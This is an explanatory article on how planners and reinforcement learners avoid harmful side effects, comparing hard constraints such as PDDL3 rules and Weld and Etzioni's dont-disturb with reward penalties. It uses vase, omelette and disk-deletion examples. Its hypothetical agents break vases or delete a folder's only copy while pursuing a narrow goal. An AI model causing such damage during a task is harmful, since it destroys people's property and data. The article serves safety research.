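# Avoiding side effects with planning constraints or with reward penalties

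## Side effects, planning problems and reward functions

An artificial agent, such as a robot or a program that manages files, works towards a formal objective, which is either a condition to bring about or a score to raise. The objective covers only a small part of the agent's surroundings. Any change the agent causes that is not part of the objective is a side effect, and some side effects are damage. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to reduce this damage. In automated planning, a branch of AI, a program works out a sequence of actions from a description of the world, and a designer can specify conditions that no plan may break. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward, and a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent does damage.

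### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration. A robot earns reward for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every disruption in advance. A reward that depends only on the box penalises none of them, so an agent that maximises it will cause major damage for even a tiny gain on the task.

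Amodei and colleagues suggested two versions of what the designer should have formalised: "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment" and "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". Under the first, the agent may not violate the constraints even if it then cannot complete the task, while the second allows some damage when the task cannot be done without it.

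*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase example with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither a broken vase nor a broken egg can be made whole again, but the robot can reach its destination without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer. A general rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would save the vase but also forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making it. A penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette, because it can be larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large gain from breaking the eggs.

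This is an argument against one very general rule, and Krakovna and colleagues grant that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. For example, a rule against breaking the vase would still let the agent break eggs. The penalty gives the right answer in both cases only if its size falls between the gain from breaking the vase and the gain from breaking the eggs, and someone has to choose that size.

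Krakovna and colleagues count the broken eggs as intended rather than as a side effect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider definition, in which a side effect is any change to the state that results from executing a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Under this definition, the broken eggs are a side effect if the goal lists only "an omelette exists". The wider definition is easier to apply mechanically, and it leaves open whether a given side effect is bad. For example, a robot that finishes its work still holding the screwdriver has caused a change that suits the robot but hampers everyone else who needs a screwdriver. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be negative on average, because the existing state of a home or an office may already reflect what people want.

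*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) uses "negative side effect" only for undesired side effects, and classifies them by properties that include severity, reversibility and avoidability. In these terms, the broken vase and the broken eggs are both irreversible, but only the broken vase is avoidable. A mark on a wall is reversible, though the agent may need someone else to repaint it.

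They also look at a cause of damage that is missing from the vase story. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. It was doing its job, perhaps optimally given the information it had, but its model of the world was too narrow. Klassen and colleagues consider only incomplete goals, but they acknowledge a related limit of their own method, which is that the agent's representation has to be rich enough to tell whether a vase is broken. Neither a rule nor a penalty about vases can work if the agent's model doesn't include vases.

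### Planning problems

The basic form of a planning problem takes its name from STRIPS, a problem-solving program that Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, designed for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. In the modern version that Klassen and colleagues use, a STRIPS problem has four parts, ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a finite set of fluents, the true-or-false facts about the world that actions can change, such as "the vase is intact".
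- I is the set of fluents that are true at the start. All others are false.
- A is the set of actions. Each action *a* has a precondition list Pre(*a*), an add list Add(*a*) and a delete list Del(*a*).
- G is the set of fluents that must be true at the end.

An action *a* is possible in a state *s* when every fluent in Pre(*a*) is true there. The action removes the fluents on its delete list and then adds those on its add list, which gives the state (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*). Fluents on neither list keep their values. Nilsson and Fikes used this convention to deal with the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state containing all of G.

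The robot and its box fit this form. The fluents are *box-left*, *box-by-wall*, *box-right* and *vase-intact*, with *box-left* and *vase-intact* true at the start and *box-right* as the goal. The action *push-straight* requires *box-left*, adds *box-right*, and deletes both *box-left* and *vase-intact*. A detour takes two actions, one that pushes the box to the wall and one that pushes it along the wall to the right-hand side, and neither affects the vase. Both routes achieve the goal, so both are plans, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan returns *push-straight*. The action model (the description of when each action is possible and what it changes) includes the breakage, but the goal does not include *vase-intact*.

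Designers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The fifth International Planning Competition describes PDDL on its page *PDDL3.0* as the standard language for encoding planning domains. Drew McDermott developed the original version with the help of the 1998 competition's committee. The organisers of the fifth competition introduced PDDL3, which adds statements about the whole course of a plan, including every state on the way to the goal.

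Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, distinguish two ways of using such statements. A hard constraint, which they call a strong constraint, is a condition that every valid plan must satisfy. Adding `(always (vase-intact))` to the problem makes *push-straight* invalid, leaving only the detour. A preference, or soft constraint, is a condition that a plan may break for a stated penalty. The designer writes `(preference keep-vase (always (vase-intact)))` and gives a violation of *keep-vase* a weight in the metric, a formula that the planner minimizes. Suppose each action adds 1 to the metric and the weight is 8. Pushing straight through then totals 9 and the detour totals 2, so the planner chooses the detour. With a weight of 0.5, pushing straight through totals only 1.5, so the planner chooses that and breaks the vase.

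### Markov decision processes

In a STRIPS problem, every action has one known result, and a plan either reaches the goal or fails. Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which allows for chance and degrees of success. Krakovna and colleagues write an MDP as (*S*, *A*, *r*, *p*, γ), where *S* is the set of states and *A* is the set of actions. At time *t*, the agent is in state *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, takes action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and receives the reward *r*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>). The environment then moves to state *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> with probability *p*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

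A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

E[ *r*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + γ·*r*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + γ²·*r*(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) + … ]

With a reward function, the vase problem arises when the agent gets the same reward whether or not the vase breaks. The designer can lower the reward by adding a penalty for a specific event, such as a breakage, or an impact penalty, which grows the more the agent changes its environment.

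An MDP describes a problem but not how to solve it. A program that already knows the transition probabilities *p* and the reward function *r* can calculate a good policy before it acts, which is called planning. In reinforcement learning, the environment is unknown, and the agent has to learn by acting what its actions do and what rewards they bring.

### Three separate choices

A designer makes three decisions about side effects: where the criterion for damage comes from, whether to apply it as a constraint or a penalty, and what kind of program searches for the behaviour. The phrase "constraints or penalties" makes these sound like a single decision between a planner with written rules and a learner with a penalty in its reward.

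A designer can write the criterion for side effects by hand, or an agent can learn it. A handwritten criterion can be narrow ("do not break this vase") or a general formula that measures change of any kind. A general formula is appealing because people rarely state all their conditions. Someone who asks a robot to move a box also wants it not to scratch the furniture or bump into anyone, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out, but would not think to mention it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it begins with no information about the harm or its penalty and learns from the user's feedback. Amodei and colleagues proposed training a penalty across many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both avoid knocking over furniture.

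Agents can also learn under hard limits. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that may change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted. The agent asks the user about other features, and the answers determine what the limit covers, but the limit remains absolute.

When avoiding side effects conflicts with the task, the task's reward can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a penalty of −100 for a collision. An agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the designer has scaled the penalty badly. Constraints can also make the search easier, which is partly why Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, preferred them to a full numerical scale of harm. Their planner can stop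 at any plan that reaches the goal and meets the constraints, while a planner that wants the best plan has to examine every plan in the worst case. Weld and Etzioni conceded that their constraints express less than a numerical scale would.

Penalties can be used in planning as well as in learning, since many planners minimise a cost. Keyder and Geffner (2014) showed in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that a planner needs no special machinery for soft goals, which are conditions that have value at the end of a plan but are not compulsory. Their method adds a phase after the ordinary plan in which the planner must take one of two artificial actions for each soft goal. The *collect* action has zero cost but is possible only if the condition holds. The *forgo* action is possible only if the condition fails, and its cost equals the condition's value. If an intact vase is worth 8, a plan that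 breaks it has to end with a *forgo* action costing 8. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can then make the trade-off with no changes to its code. Klassen and colleagues adapted this method to side effects.

Some reinforcement learners are also subject to hard constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a component called a shield, which uses a formal safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. One version gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. Another lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice only when it is unsafe. Both versions block unsafe actions regardless of how much reward they would earn. The shield guarantees that the learner follows the rule during and after training, provided that the coarse model covers everything the real environment can do.

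A constrained MDP falls between a hard constraint and a reward penalty. It measures damage separately from reward, as a cost, and seeks the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a threshold. The threshold is a hard limit because no reward can compensate for exceeding it, but it applies only to the average cost. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) applies the idea to an industrial process with a maximum temperature, and notes that the constraint does not prohibit individual violations.

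Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that an acceptable average cost makes no sense where any violation is a catastrophe, so they set the threshold at zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the probability of any violation is also zero. They prove that an idealised version of their method converges to zero expected cost in finite MDPs whenever a violation-free policy exists, but the practical version only approximates the idealised one. The requirement applies only to the finished policy, and they assume that training, during which violations can still occur, takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

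| Work | Origin of the criterion | Limit or price | What searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni | written | limit | planner |
| Keyder and Geffner | written | price | planner |
| Zhang and colleagues | learned from the user's answers | limit | planner |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | written | limit | reinforcement learner |
| Krakovna and colleagues | written, as a general formula | price | reinforcement learner |
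| Amodei and colleagues (a proposal) | learned over many tasks | price | reinforcement learner |

### The disk example

These methods can be compared on a small problem adapted from a scenario by Weld and Etzioni. In the scenario, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds, but the user then finds that it deleted irreplaceable documents without backing them up to tape.

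In the version used here, an agent must free 40 GB on a disk. Only one folder is large enough, and it has no backup. Three fluents describe the situation: *on-disk* (the folder is on the disk), *backed-up* (a copy exists elsewhere) and *space-free* (the 40 GB are available). At the start, only *on-disk* is true, and the goal is to make *space-free* true. The agent has two actions.

| Action | Possible when | Adds | Deletes | Steps |
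|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | *on-disk* | *space-free* | *on-disk* | 1 |
| back up | *on-disk* | *backed-up* | nothing | 5 |

The owner has lost the data if *on-disk* and *backed-up* are both false. For a reinforcement learner, success is worth 20 and each step costs 1, with no discounting. A planner can use the same step costs to compare plans. The agent can take three courses:

- delete the folder;
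- back up the folder, then delete it;
- refuse, and leave the disk as it is.

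## Hard rules in a planner: leave alone, put back, always avoid

A planner given only the goal *space-free* will delete the folder, since that takes one step and backing it up first takes six in all. To prevent this, the designer has to state what must survive, and the planner has to check for it. Weld and Etzioni worked out a way to do both in 1994, starting from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. They wanted a version that a planner could follow with a reasonable amount of computation, and defined two kinds of constraint. `dont-disturb` protects a condition throughout the plan, while `restore` lets the agent make a condition false as long as it is true again by the end.

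Weld and Etzioni first considered more general solutions. A designer could describe harm in a full temporal logic and make the agent prove that each action is harmless before taking it, but such proofs are computationally intractable. A designer could also tune a simple reactive agent by hand until it behaved safely, but would have to repeat the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. They chose instead to restrict what a rule can state so that a planner could check it quickly.

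### Leaving things alone

A `dont-disturb` constraint contains one logical sentence, C. For the agent that deletes files to free disk space, Weld and Etzioni wrote:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for any file. The agent therefore must not take any action that leaves a file missing from both the disk and the tape.

For the formal definition, let W<sub>0</sub> describe the world at the start and W<sub>j</sub> describe it after the *j*-th action. A sequence of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every substitution θ:

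if W<sub>0</sub> ⊨ Cθ then W<sub>j</sub> ⊨ Cθ

Here θ replaces the variables in C with particular objects, and ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right.

The "if" part limits the rule to new violations. Suppose C is the condition that all of Gore's files are read-protected, but his `.plan` file is readable at the start. The agent must not make any of his other files readable, but it doesn't have to protect `.plan`.

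Without this limit, a rule could simply require C to be true, and designers could write two rules that no state satisfies together. No algorithm can detect every such conflict. These conflicts cannot arise with `dont-disturb`, because an agent that does nothing satisfies every constraint. A designer can even protect both a fact and its negation, which means that the agent may not change whether the fact is true.

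The guarantee depends on the usual assumptions of classical planning: the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly the effects in its description. If the tape is faulty, or a colleague wipes it between the backup and the deletion, a plan can pass every check and still lose the data. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the assumptions of a static world and complete information most needed weakening, and left that problem open.

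### The violation test and the four repairs

Their planner builds a plan backwards from the goal. It picks a condition that is not yet true and looks for an action that would achieve it. Before adding the action, it compares each of the action's effects, E, with each constraint, C, and calculates violation(E, C), the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the result is "false", there is no conflict, and if it is "true", the effect is certain to break the constraint. Otherwise the result is a logical expression. For example, if an effect makes P false and the constraint protects P ∨ Q, the constraint breaks only when Q is false too:

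violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q

When the result is anything other than "false", the planner has to use one of four repairs:

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the action does no new damage, and the planner can add it.
- **Confront.** Some effects happen only when a condition S holds. The planner can add the action if it also adds a subgoal that S be false when the action takes place.
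- **Evade.** The planner makes sure that the violation condition will be false after the action. It works out what must be true beforehand for that to happen, a calculation called regression, and adds the result as a subgoal.
- **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and backtracks to look for another way to achieve the condition.

In the disk example, the constraint is dont-disturb(*on-disk* ∨ *backed-up*). Only *delete* can make *space-free* true, so the planner tests that action. *Delete* makes *on-disk* false. violation(¬*on-disk*, *on-disk* ∨ *backed-up*) is ¬*backed-up*, so the deletion violates the constraint only if there is no backup.

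The planner cannot disavow this effect, because the folder is on the disk at the start, and it cannot confront the effect, because *delete* removes the folder under all conditions. It can evade the effect by ensuring that *backed-up* is true after the deletion. Since *delete* neither makes nor destroys backups, *backed-up* must also be true before the deletion. The planner adds this as a subgoal and finds the action *back up*, which achieves it and breaks no constraint. The finished plan backs up the folder and then deletes it.

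If the agent could not make a backup, evasion would fail and the planner would have to refuse *delete*. No other action frees the space, so the planner would find no plan and the agent would leave the disk as it is. Weld and Etzioni intended this, since they ranked `dont-disturb` above direct orders. The constraint's wording matters as much as its rank. Under dont-disturb(*on-disk*), the violation test returns "true" for *delete*, and the agent refuses the task even when it could make a backup.

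Each test is fast. Once the planner has rewritten the constraint in a standard form, the test takes O(*ec*) time, where *e* is the number of facts that the action's effects change and *c* is the number of facts in the constraint. For *delete* and the disk constraint, both numbers are 2. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or even to search forever. When an effect contains variables that the planner has not yet tied to particular objects, the test is conservative, so the planner may miss a safe plan but will not accept an unsafe one.

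### Putting things back

Many conditions matter only once the agent has finished. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files, and nobody minds if it compresses them again afterwards. The constraint restore(compressed(*f*)) covers this case. A plan for the goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every substitution θ:

if W<sub>0</sub> ⊨ Cθ then W<sub>n</sub> ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Only the final state, W<sub>n</sub>, counts. The last part of the formula exempts conditions that the goal contradicts, so if the user asks for an uncompressed file, the agent can leave it uncompressed.

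The planner handles `restore` in two phases. In the first, it ignores the `restore` constraints and finds a plan that achieves the goal and satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint. In the second, it runs the violation test again on the effects of the plan's actions, now against the `restore` constraints. If an effect undoes a condition that was true at the start, the planner adds that condition as a clean-up goal and tries to extend the plan to meet it. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner tests the clean-up actions too. It can then add a step to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs.

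If the planner cannot find a way to meet a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next. `dont-disturb` therefore takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over `restore`. With restore(*on-disk* ∨ *backed-up*) in the disk example, the planner would first choose *delete* and then insert *back up* before it. If backups were impossible, it would abandon the clean-up goal, and the agent would delete the only copy of the data. This is more lenient than the formal definition, under which a mess is acceptable only when the goal requires it.

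The two-phase method can also miss a tidy plan. Suppose actions A<sub>x</sub> and A<sub>y</sub> would both achieve the goal safely, but A<sub>x</sub> leaves a mess that nothing can clean up. If the planner picks A<sub>x</sub> in the first phase, the second phase fails, although A<sub>y</sub> would have left no mess. The planner could reconsider its first choice, but it might have to search every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they looked at. They thought this was because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse, and because an agent can usually complete its clean-up goals one after another in any order. They gave no measurements to support this explanation.

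Neither primitive deals well with resources that the agent has to use up. Weld and Etzioni, too, used the example of an omelette, and asked how many eggs the agent should break. They suggested a third constraint, `min-consume`, which would make the agent use as little of a resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least may bring back the exhaustive search they had been trying to avoid. Later planners that search for the plan with the fewest side effects take on this harder problem.

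Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, but `dont-disturb` and `restore` cover only what the agent does. Weld and Etzioni considered giving each constraint an argument that names whose actions it covers, so that an agent could clean up after Sam, or after everyone. They noted that such an agent wouldn't know what other people were trying to do, so it might tidy away something they were still using. It might also neglect useful work to keep watch for danger.

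### PDDL3 constraints

Weld and Etzioni built their test into the planner. With PDDL3, the designer instead writes the rules in the problem description, and any planner that supports the language can apply them. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) also allows designers to put constraints in the domain file, which holds the action model shared by many problems. These constraints are meant for laws and operating procedures, which every plan must respect even though the agent is physically able to break them.

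A PDDL3 constraint applies to a plan's trajectory, which is the sequence of states S<sub>0</sub>, S<sub>1</sub>, …, S<sub>n</sub> that the plan passes through, with the time of each. In the definitions below, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state.

- `(always φ)` requires φ to be true in every state, including the first. `(always (or (on-disk) (backed-up)))` keeps the data in existence throughout.
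- `(sometime φ)` requires φ to be true in at least one state. `(sometime (backed-up))` requires a backup to exist at some point.
- `(at-most-once φ)` allows φ to be true for only one unbroken stretch of states. Under `(at-most-once (on-disk))`, the agent may not put the folder back on the disk after removing it.
- `(sometime-before φ ψ)` requires that if φ is true in some state, ψ was true in an earlier one. `(sometime-before (space-free) (backed-up))` requires a backup to have existed before the space became free.
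- `(sometime-after φ ψ)` requires that if φ is true in some state, ψ is true in that state or a later one. `(sometime-after (space-free) (backed-up))` would accept a backup made after the space became free, if the agent had a way to make one.
- `(within t φ)` requires φ to be true in some state no later than time *t*. In plans without durations, *t* counts the points at which actions take effect. `(within 2 (space-free))` therefore leaves room for both *back up* and *delete*, while `(within 1 (space-free))` leaves room only for *delete*.

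Other operators include `always-within`, which sets a deadline each time a condition arises. For example, a rover whose energy drops below 5 might have to reach a recharging point within 10 time units.

In the disk example, the goal and the constraint are:

```
(:goal (space-free))
(:constraints
  (always (or (on-disk) (backed-up))))
```

Deleting the folder straight away produces the states {*on-disk*} and {*space-free*}. The second state contains neither *on-disk* nor *backed-up*, so the plan is invalid. Backing up the folder first produces the states {*on-disk*}, {*on-disk*, *backed-up*} and {*backed-up*, *space-free*}, which all satisfy the constraint.

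In this example, `always` has the same effect as `dont-disturb`, but the two differ if the condition is false at the start. If the folder had disappeared before the agent began, `dont-disturb` would not restrict the agent, while `always` would make every plan invalid.

The choice of operator can also matter. If the agent had an action for erasing backups, `sometime-before` would let it back up the folder, erase the backup and then delete the folder, because a backup existed earlier. An `always` constraint would forbid this. All the operators describe only states that the plan passes through, so a designer cannot use them to require that the agent could still recover the folder if asked.

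Designers still use these constraints. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules for four robot-inspired domains in PDDL3 and solved the problems with an existing planner, OPTIC. They checked each plan with a separate program, VAL, and used the plans that passed as training examples for a language model.

### Preferences and their costs

A designer can also write the disk rule as a preference, like the earlier one for the vase:

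```
(:constraints
  (preference keep-data
    (always (or (on-disk) (backed-up)))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (steps) (* 10 (is-violated keep-data))))
```

`steps` is a counter that each action raises by its step cost. Deleting the folder immediately scores 1 + 10 = 11 and backing it up first scores 6, so the planner backs it up, as it would with any weight above 5. If no backup were possible, the planner would delete the folder whatever the weight, because the goal is still compulsory. It could leave the folder alone only if the designer made the goal a preference too.

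The expression `is-violated` counts broken preferences, so the result depends on how the designer groups them. Gerevini and Long gave an example with tourists who should all visit Paris. If one preference covers the whole group, the count is 1 whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do. If each tourist has a separate preference, the count is the number of tourists who miss it. Similarly, if a single preference protects every folder on a disk, losing a second folder does not raise the count. The count also does not reflect how badly a plan breaks a preference, so a condition that fails for one moment adds as much as one that fails throughout.

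The weights can be hard to choose. To make a rule take priority over time or fuel, a designer has to give it a weight higher than any possible saving, and may not know how large the savings could be. Gerevini and Long suggested a workaround for time:

`(:metric minimize (+ (is-violated C) (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time)))))`

The part that depends on time stays below 1 for any positive plan duration. Breaking C adds 1, so a plan that satisfies C always scores better than one that doesn't.

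With ordinary weights, the best plan may break every preference. In another of their examples, a person has three jobs to finish and would also like to take a coffee break, to take it when everyone else does, and to review a paper. Each hour adds 5 to a plan's score, missing the shared break adds 4, taking no break at all adds 2, and leaving the paper unreviewed adds 1. The lowest score is best. A four-hour plan that does only the three jobs scores 27, a six-hour plan that also includes the review and a solitary break scores 34, and an eight-hour plan that satisfies all three preferences scores 40.

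### Compiling the rules away

Many planners accept only a start, a goal and a set of actions. A designer can still use these planners by translating a problem with constraints into an ordinary problem whose plans all obey those constraints. Researchers call this compiling the constraints away.

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, describe a particularly simple method, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC). To compile `(always φ)`, LCC adds φ to the precondition of every action, so that no action is possible in a state that breaks the rule. To check the last state, it also requires every plan to end with a new action, *fin*, which has the same precondition. In the disk example, *delete* is still possible at the start, but it leads to a state in which the agent can do nothing, not even *fin*, so the planner detects the violation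 one step late.

An earlier compiler, TCORE, avoids the delay. Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, used regression, the same calculation that Weld and Etzioni's planner uses to evade a violation. To find out what must be true before an action for φ to be true after it, TCORE replaces each fact *f* in φ with the following condition:

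the action adds *f*, or *f* is already true and the action does not delete it

For *delete* and the condition *on-disk* ∨ *backed-up*, TCORE replaces *on-disk* with "false" and leaves *backed-up* unchanged. The condition reduces to *backed-up*, which TCORE adds to the precondition of *delete*. TCORE derives this requirement before the search begins, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner derived it during the search.

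Rules about order also need a record of what has happened so far. For `(sometime-before (space-free) (backed-up))`, TCORE adds a new fluent that becomes true once a backup has existed, and *delete* then requires that fluent. A plan that breaks an `always`, `at-most-once` or `sometime-before` constraint can't repair it later, so TCORE blocks any action that would break one. A plan can still meet an unmet `sometime` or `sometime-after` constraint later, so TCORE records whether the constraint is met and adds that record to the goal. Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, had already shown how to compile preferences directly.

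Other compilers turn each rule into an automaton, a machine that reads the plan's states one by one and tracks whether the plan can still satisfy the rule. Automata can handle more complicated rules than PDDL3 allows, but in the worst case their size is doubly exponential in the length of the rule. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, used automata for robots that must plan both actions and physical movements. Their compiler starts every plan with a token called *Valid*, which is deleted by any action that irreparably breaks a rule. The goal requires *Valid*, and no action can restore it, so a planner using common search heuristics can detect that the goal is unreachable and drop the plan. In one demonstration, a robot moved two blocks across a table in a required order while keeping them out of a danger zone.

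Bonassi and colleagues compared TCORE with five other systems on 416 problems from five competition domains. TCORE solved 311, the best automaton-based compiler solved 235, and OPTIC, which handles PDDL3 constraints directly, solved 228. In one domain, TCORE solved only 22 of 98 problems, while the automaton-based compiler solved 58. This happened because TCORE has to make a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects, and some of these problems had too many combinations.

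LCC avoids this, as does a modified version of TCORE that Mantenoglou and colleagues call LiftedTCORE. On 280 new problems, the versions compiled by LCC and LiftedTCORE had 7 or 8 actions on average, while TCORE's had about 21,000. Yet the three solved similar numbers of problems (246 for LCC, 245 for TCORE and 238 for LiftedTCORE), probably because the planner they all used writes out the combinations itself. On an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints each, TCORE did best.

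### Learning which states are doomed

The simplest hard rule forbids a condition in every state. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, call this an avoid condition, ϕ, so the rule is equivalent to `(always (not ϕ))`. A planner can enforce it by discarding every state in which ϕ is true. But it may still waste time on states where ϕ is false if every route from them to the goal makes ϕ true.

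Suppose the agent in the disk example could also permanently eject the backup tape. If it does this before making a backup, the folder is still safe, but the agent can now free the space only by destroying the data. A planner that checks only for lost data will keep searching from this state, although no acceptable plan can start there.

Steinmetz and colleagues looked for groups of such states, which they call ϕ-traps. A set of states is a ϕ-trap if ϕ is true in every goal state in the set and every action that leads out of the set starts or ends in a state where ϕ is true. The agent therefore cannot get from the trap to the goal without ϕ being true at some point. In the disk example, the states with no tape, no backup and no free space form a trap together with the forbidden states, because the agent cannot make a backup and deleting the folder leads straight to a forbidden state.

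They used two methods to find traps:

1. Before the search, the planner lists every combination of a fixed number of facts, such as every pair, and adds ϕ to the list. It then removes the combinations that break the two conditions, and repeats this until the states described by the remaining combinations form a trap.
2. During the search, the planner learns from its dead ends. When it has explored a group of states and discarded every way out of it, it knows that those states are doomed. It then looks for a short description of each one, starting with a single fact that conflicts with the goal and adding others only when they are needed. The short descriptions usually cover states that the planner has not yet visited, and it can discard those too.

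Another approach groups similar states into blocks and searches the much smaller map of blocks. If every path from a block to the goal goes through a block in which ϕ is always true, the planner can discard the whole starting block.

Steinmetz and colleagues tested these methods on ten domains. They rewrote six standard domains so that restrictions hidden in the actions became avoid conditions. In one, an elevator may not carry passengers from two conflicting groups at the same time. The other four were transport domains, in which they banned combinations of road connections. To create an impossible problem, they repeatedly found a plan and banned two or three of the connections it used, until no plan was left. Every run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the number of problems solved or, in the last column, proved impossible.

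| Method | Any plan (573 problems) | Cheapest plan (573 problems) | Proof that no plan exists (290 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile: add "not ϕ" to every precondition and the goal | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Compile: automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Compile: automatically derived fact for ϕ | 152 | not tested | 65 |
| Discard states where ϕ is true | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Discard, with traps from pairs of facts | 279 | 196 | 125 |
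| Discard, with traps learned during search | 269 | 194 | 107 |
| Discard, with both kinds of trap | 279 | 198 | 139 |

Compilation did worst, largely because the planner's translator had to rewrite long avoid conditions, and their size often exploded in the process. Steinmetz and colleagues did not include TCORE, so this result doesn't contradict the good results Bonassi and colleagues got with it.

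Traps helped a lot when no plan existed but made little difference otherwise. On the impossible problems, plain discarding visited about 216 times as many states, on average, as the planner with both kinds of trap. When any plan would do, the ratio was only 2.2. One domain involves hiring divers, some of whom cannot be hired after certain others. With traps from pairs of facts, the planner proved that all 20 impossible versions had no plan, while plain discarding did so for only 7. The best version of the block method proved 101 of the 290 problems impossible, but it solved only 139 of the 573 problems in the first column.

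Proofs of impossibility matter for side effects because an agent that ranks a rule above its task can be sure it should refuse only once it knows no acceptable plan exists. Without a proof, its planner may keep searching, the risk Weld and Etzioni pointed out. However, Steinmetz and colleagues designed the impossible problems to make the avoid condition matter as much as possible, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. In three of the six rewritten domains, the only states doomed by the avoid condition were those that already broke it, and looking for traps only added time.

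## Planners that minimise change or protect other agents' options

A `dont-disturb` or `always` constraint protects a folder only if somebody thought to write it. Klassen and colleagues tried two ways to make a planner avoid damage that nobody had listed. The first is to change as few facts as possible. The second is to leave other agents able to do what they could do before, which requires some idea of what those agents might want. In both, the planner assigns a penalty to each side effect and looks for the plan with the lowest total.

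### Counting changed facts

A fluent side effect is a fluent whose value at the end of the plan differs from its value at the start, when that change is not part of the goal. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

Amodei and colleagues dismissed penalising an agent for its distance from the starting state as very naive, because the agent would also resist changes made by nature or by people. Klassen and colleagues reply that this problem matters less in classical planning, which assumes that only the agent's own actions change the world.

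The disk example shows a different weakness. Deleting the folder straight away changes one fluent outside the goal, *on-disk*. Backing it up first changes two, because *backed-up* also becomes true, so the fluent-preserving plan destroys the only copy. A designer could weight some fluents more heavily than others, as Klassen and colleagues suggest for a vase, but no set of positive weights on single fluents would help, because both plans lose *on-disk* and the safer one is also penalised for changing *backed-up*.

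### Protecting what others can do

For the second approach, Klassen and colleagues assume that agents share an environment and that each has its own set of actions. After one agent carries out its plan, some agent, possibly the same one, may want to do something else. They compare this to roommates who cook separately in one kitchen and should each leave it usable for whoever cooks next.

A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could reach a certain goal before the plan but not afterwards. It has a policy side effect if a particular policy that used to reach the goal no longer does. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for each policy that would have reached the goal. The reverse does not hold, because the agent may still have another policy that reaches the goal.

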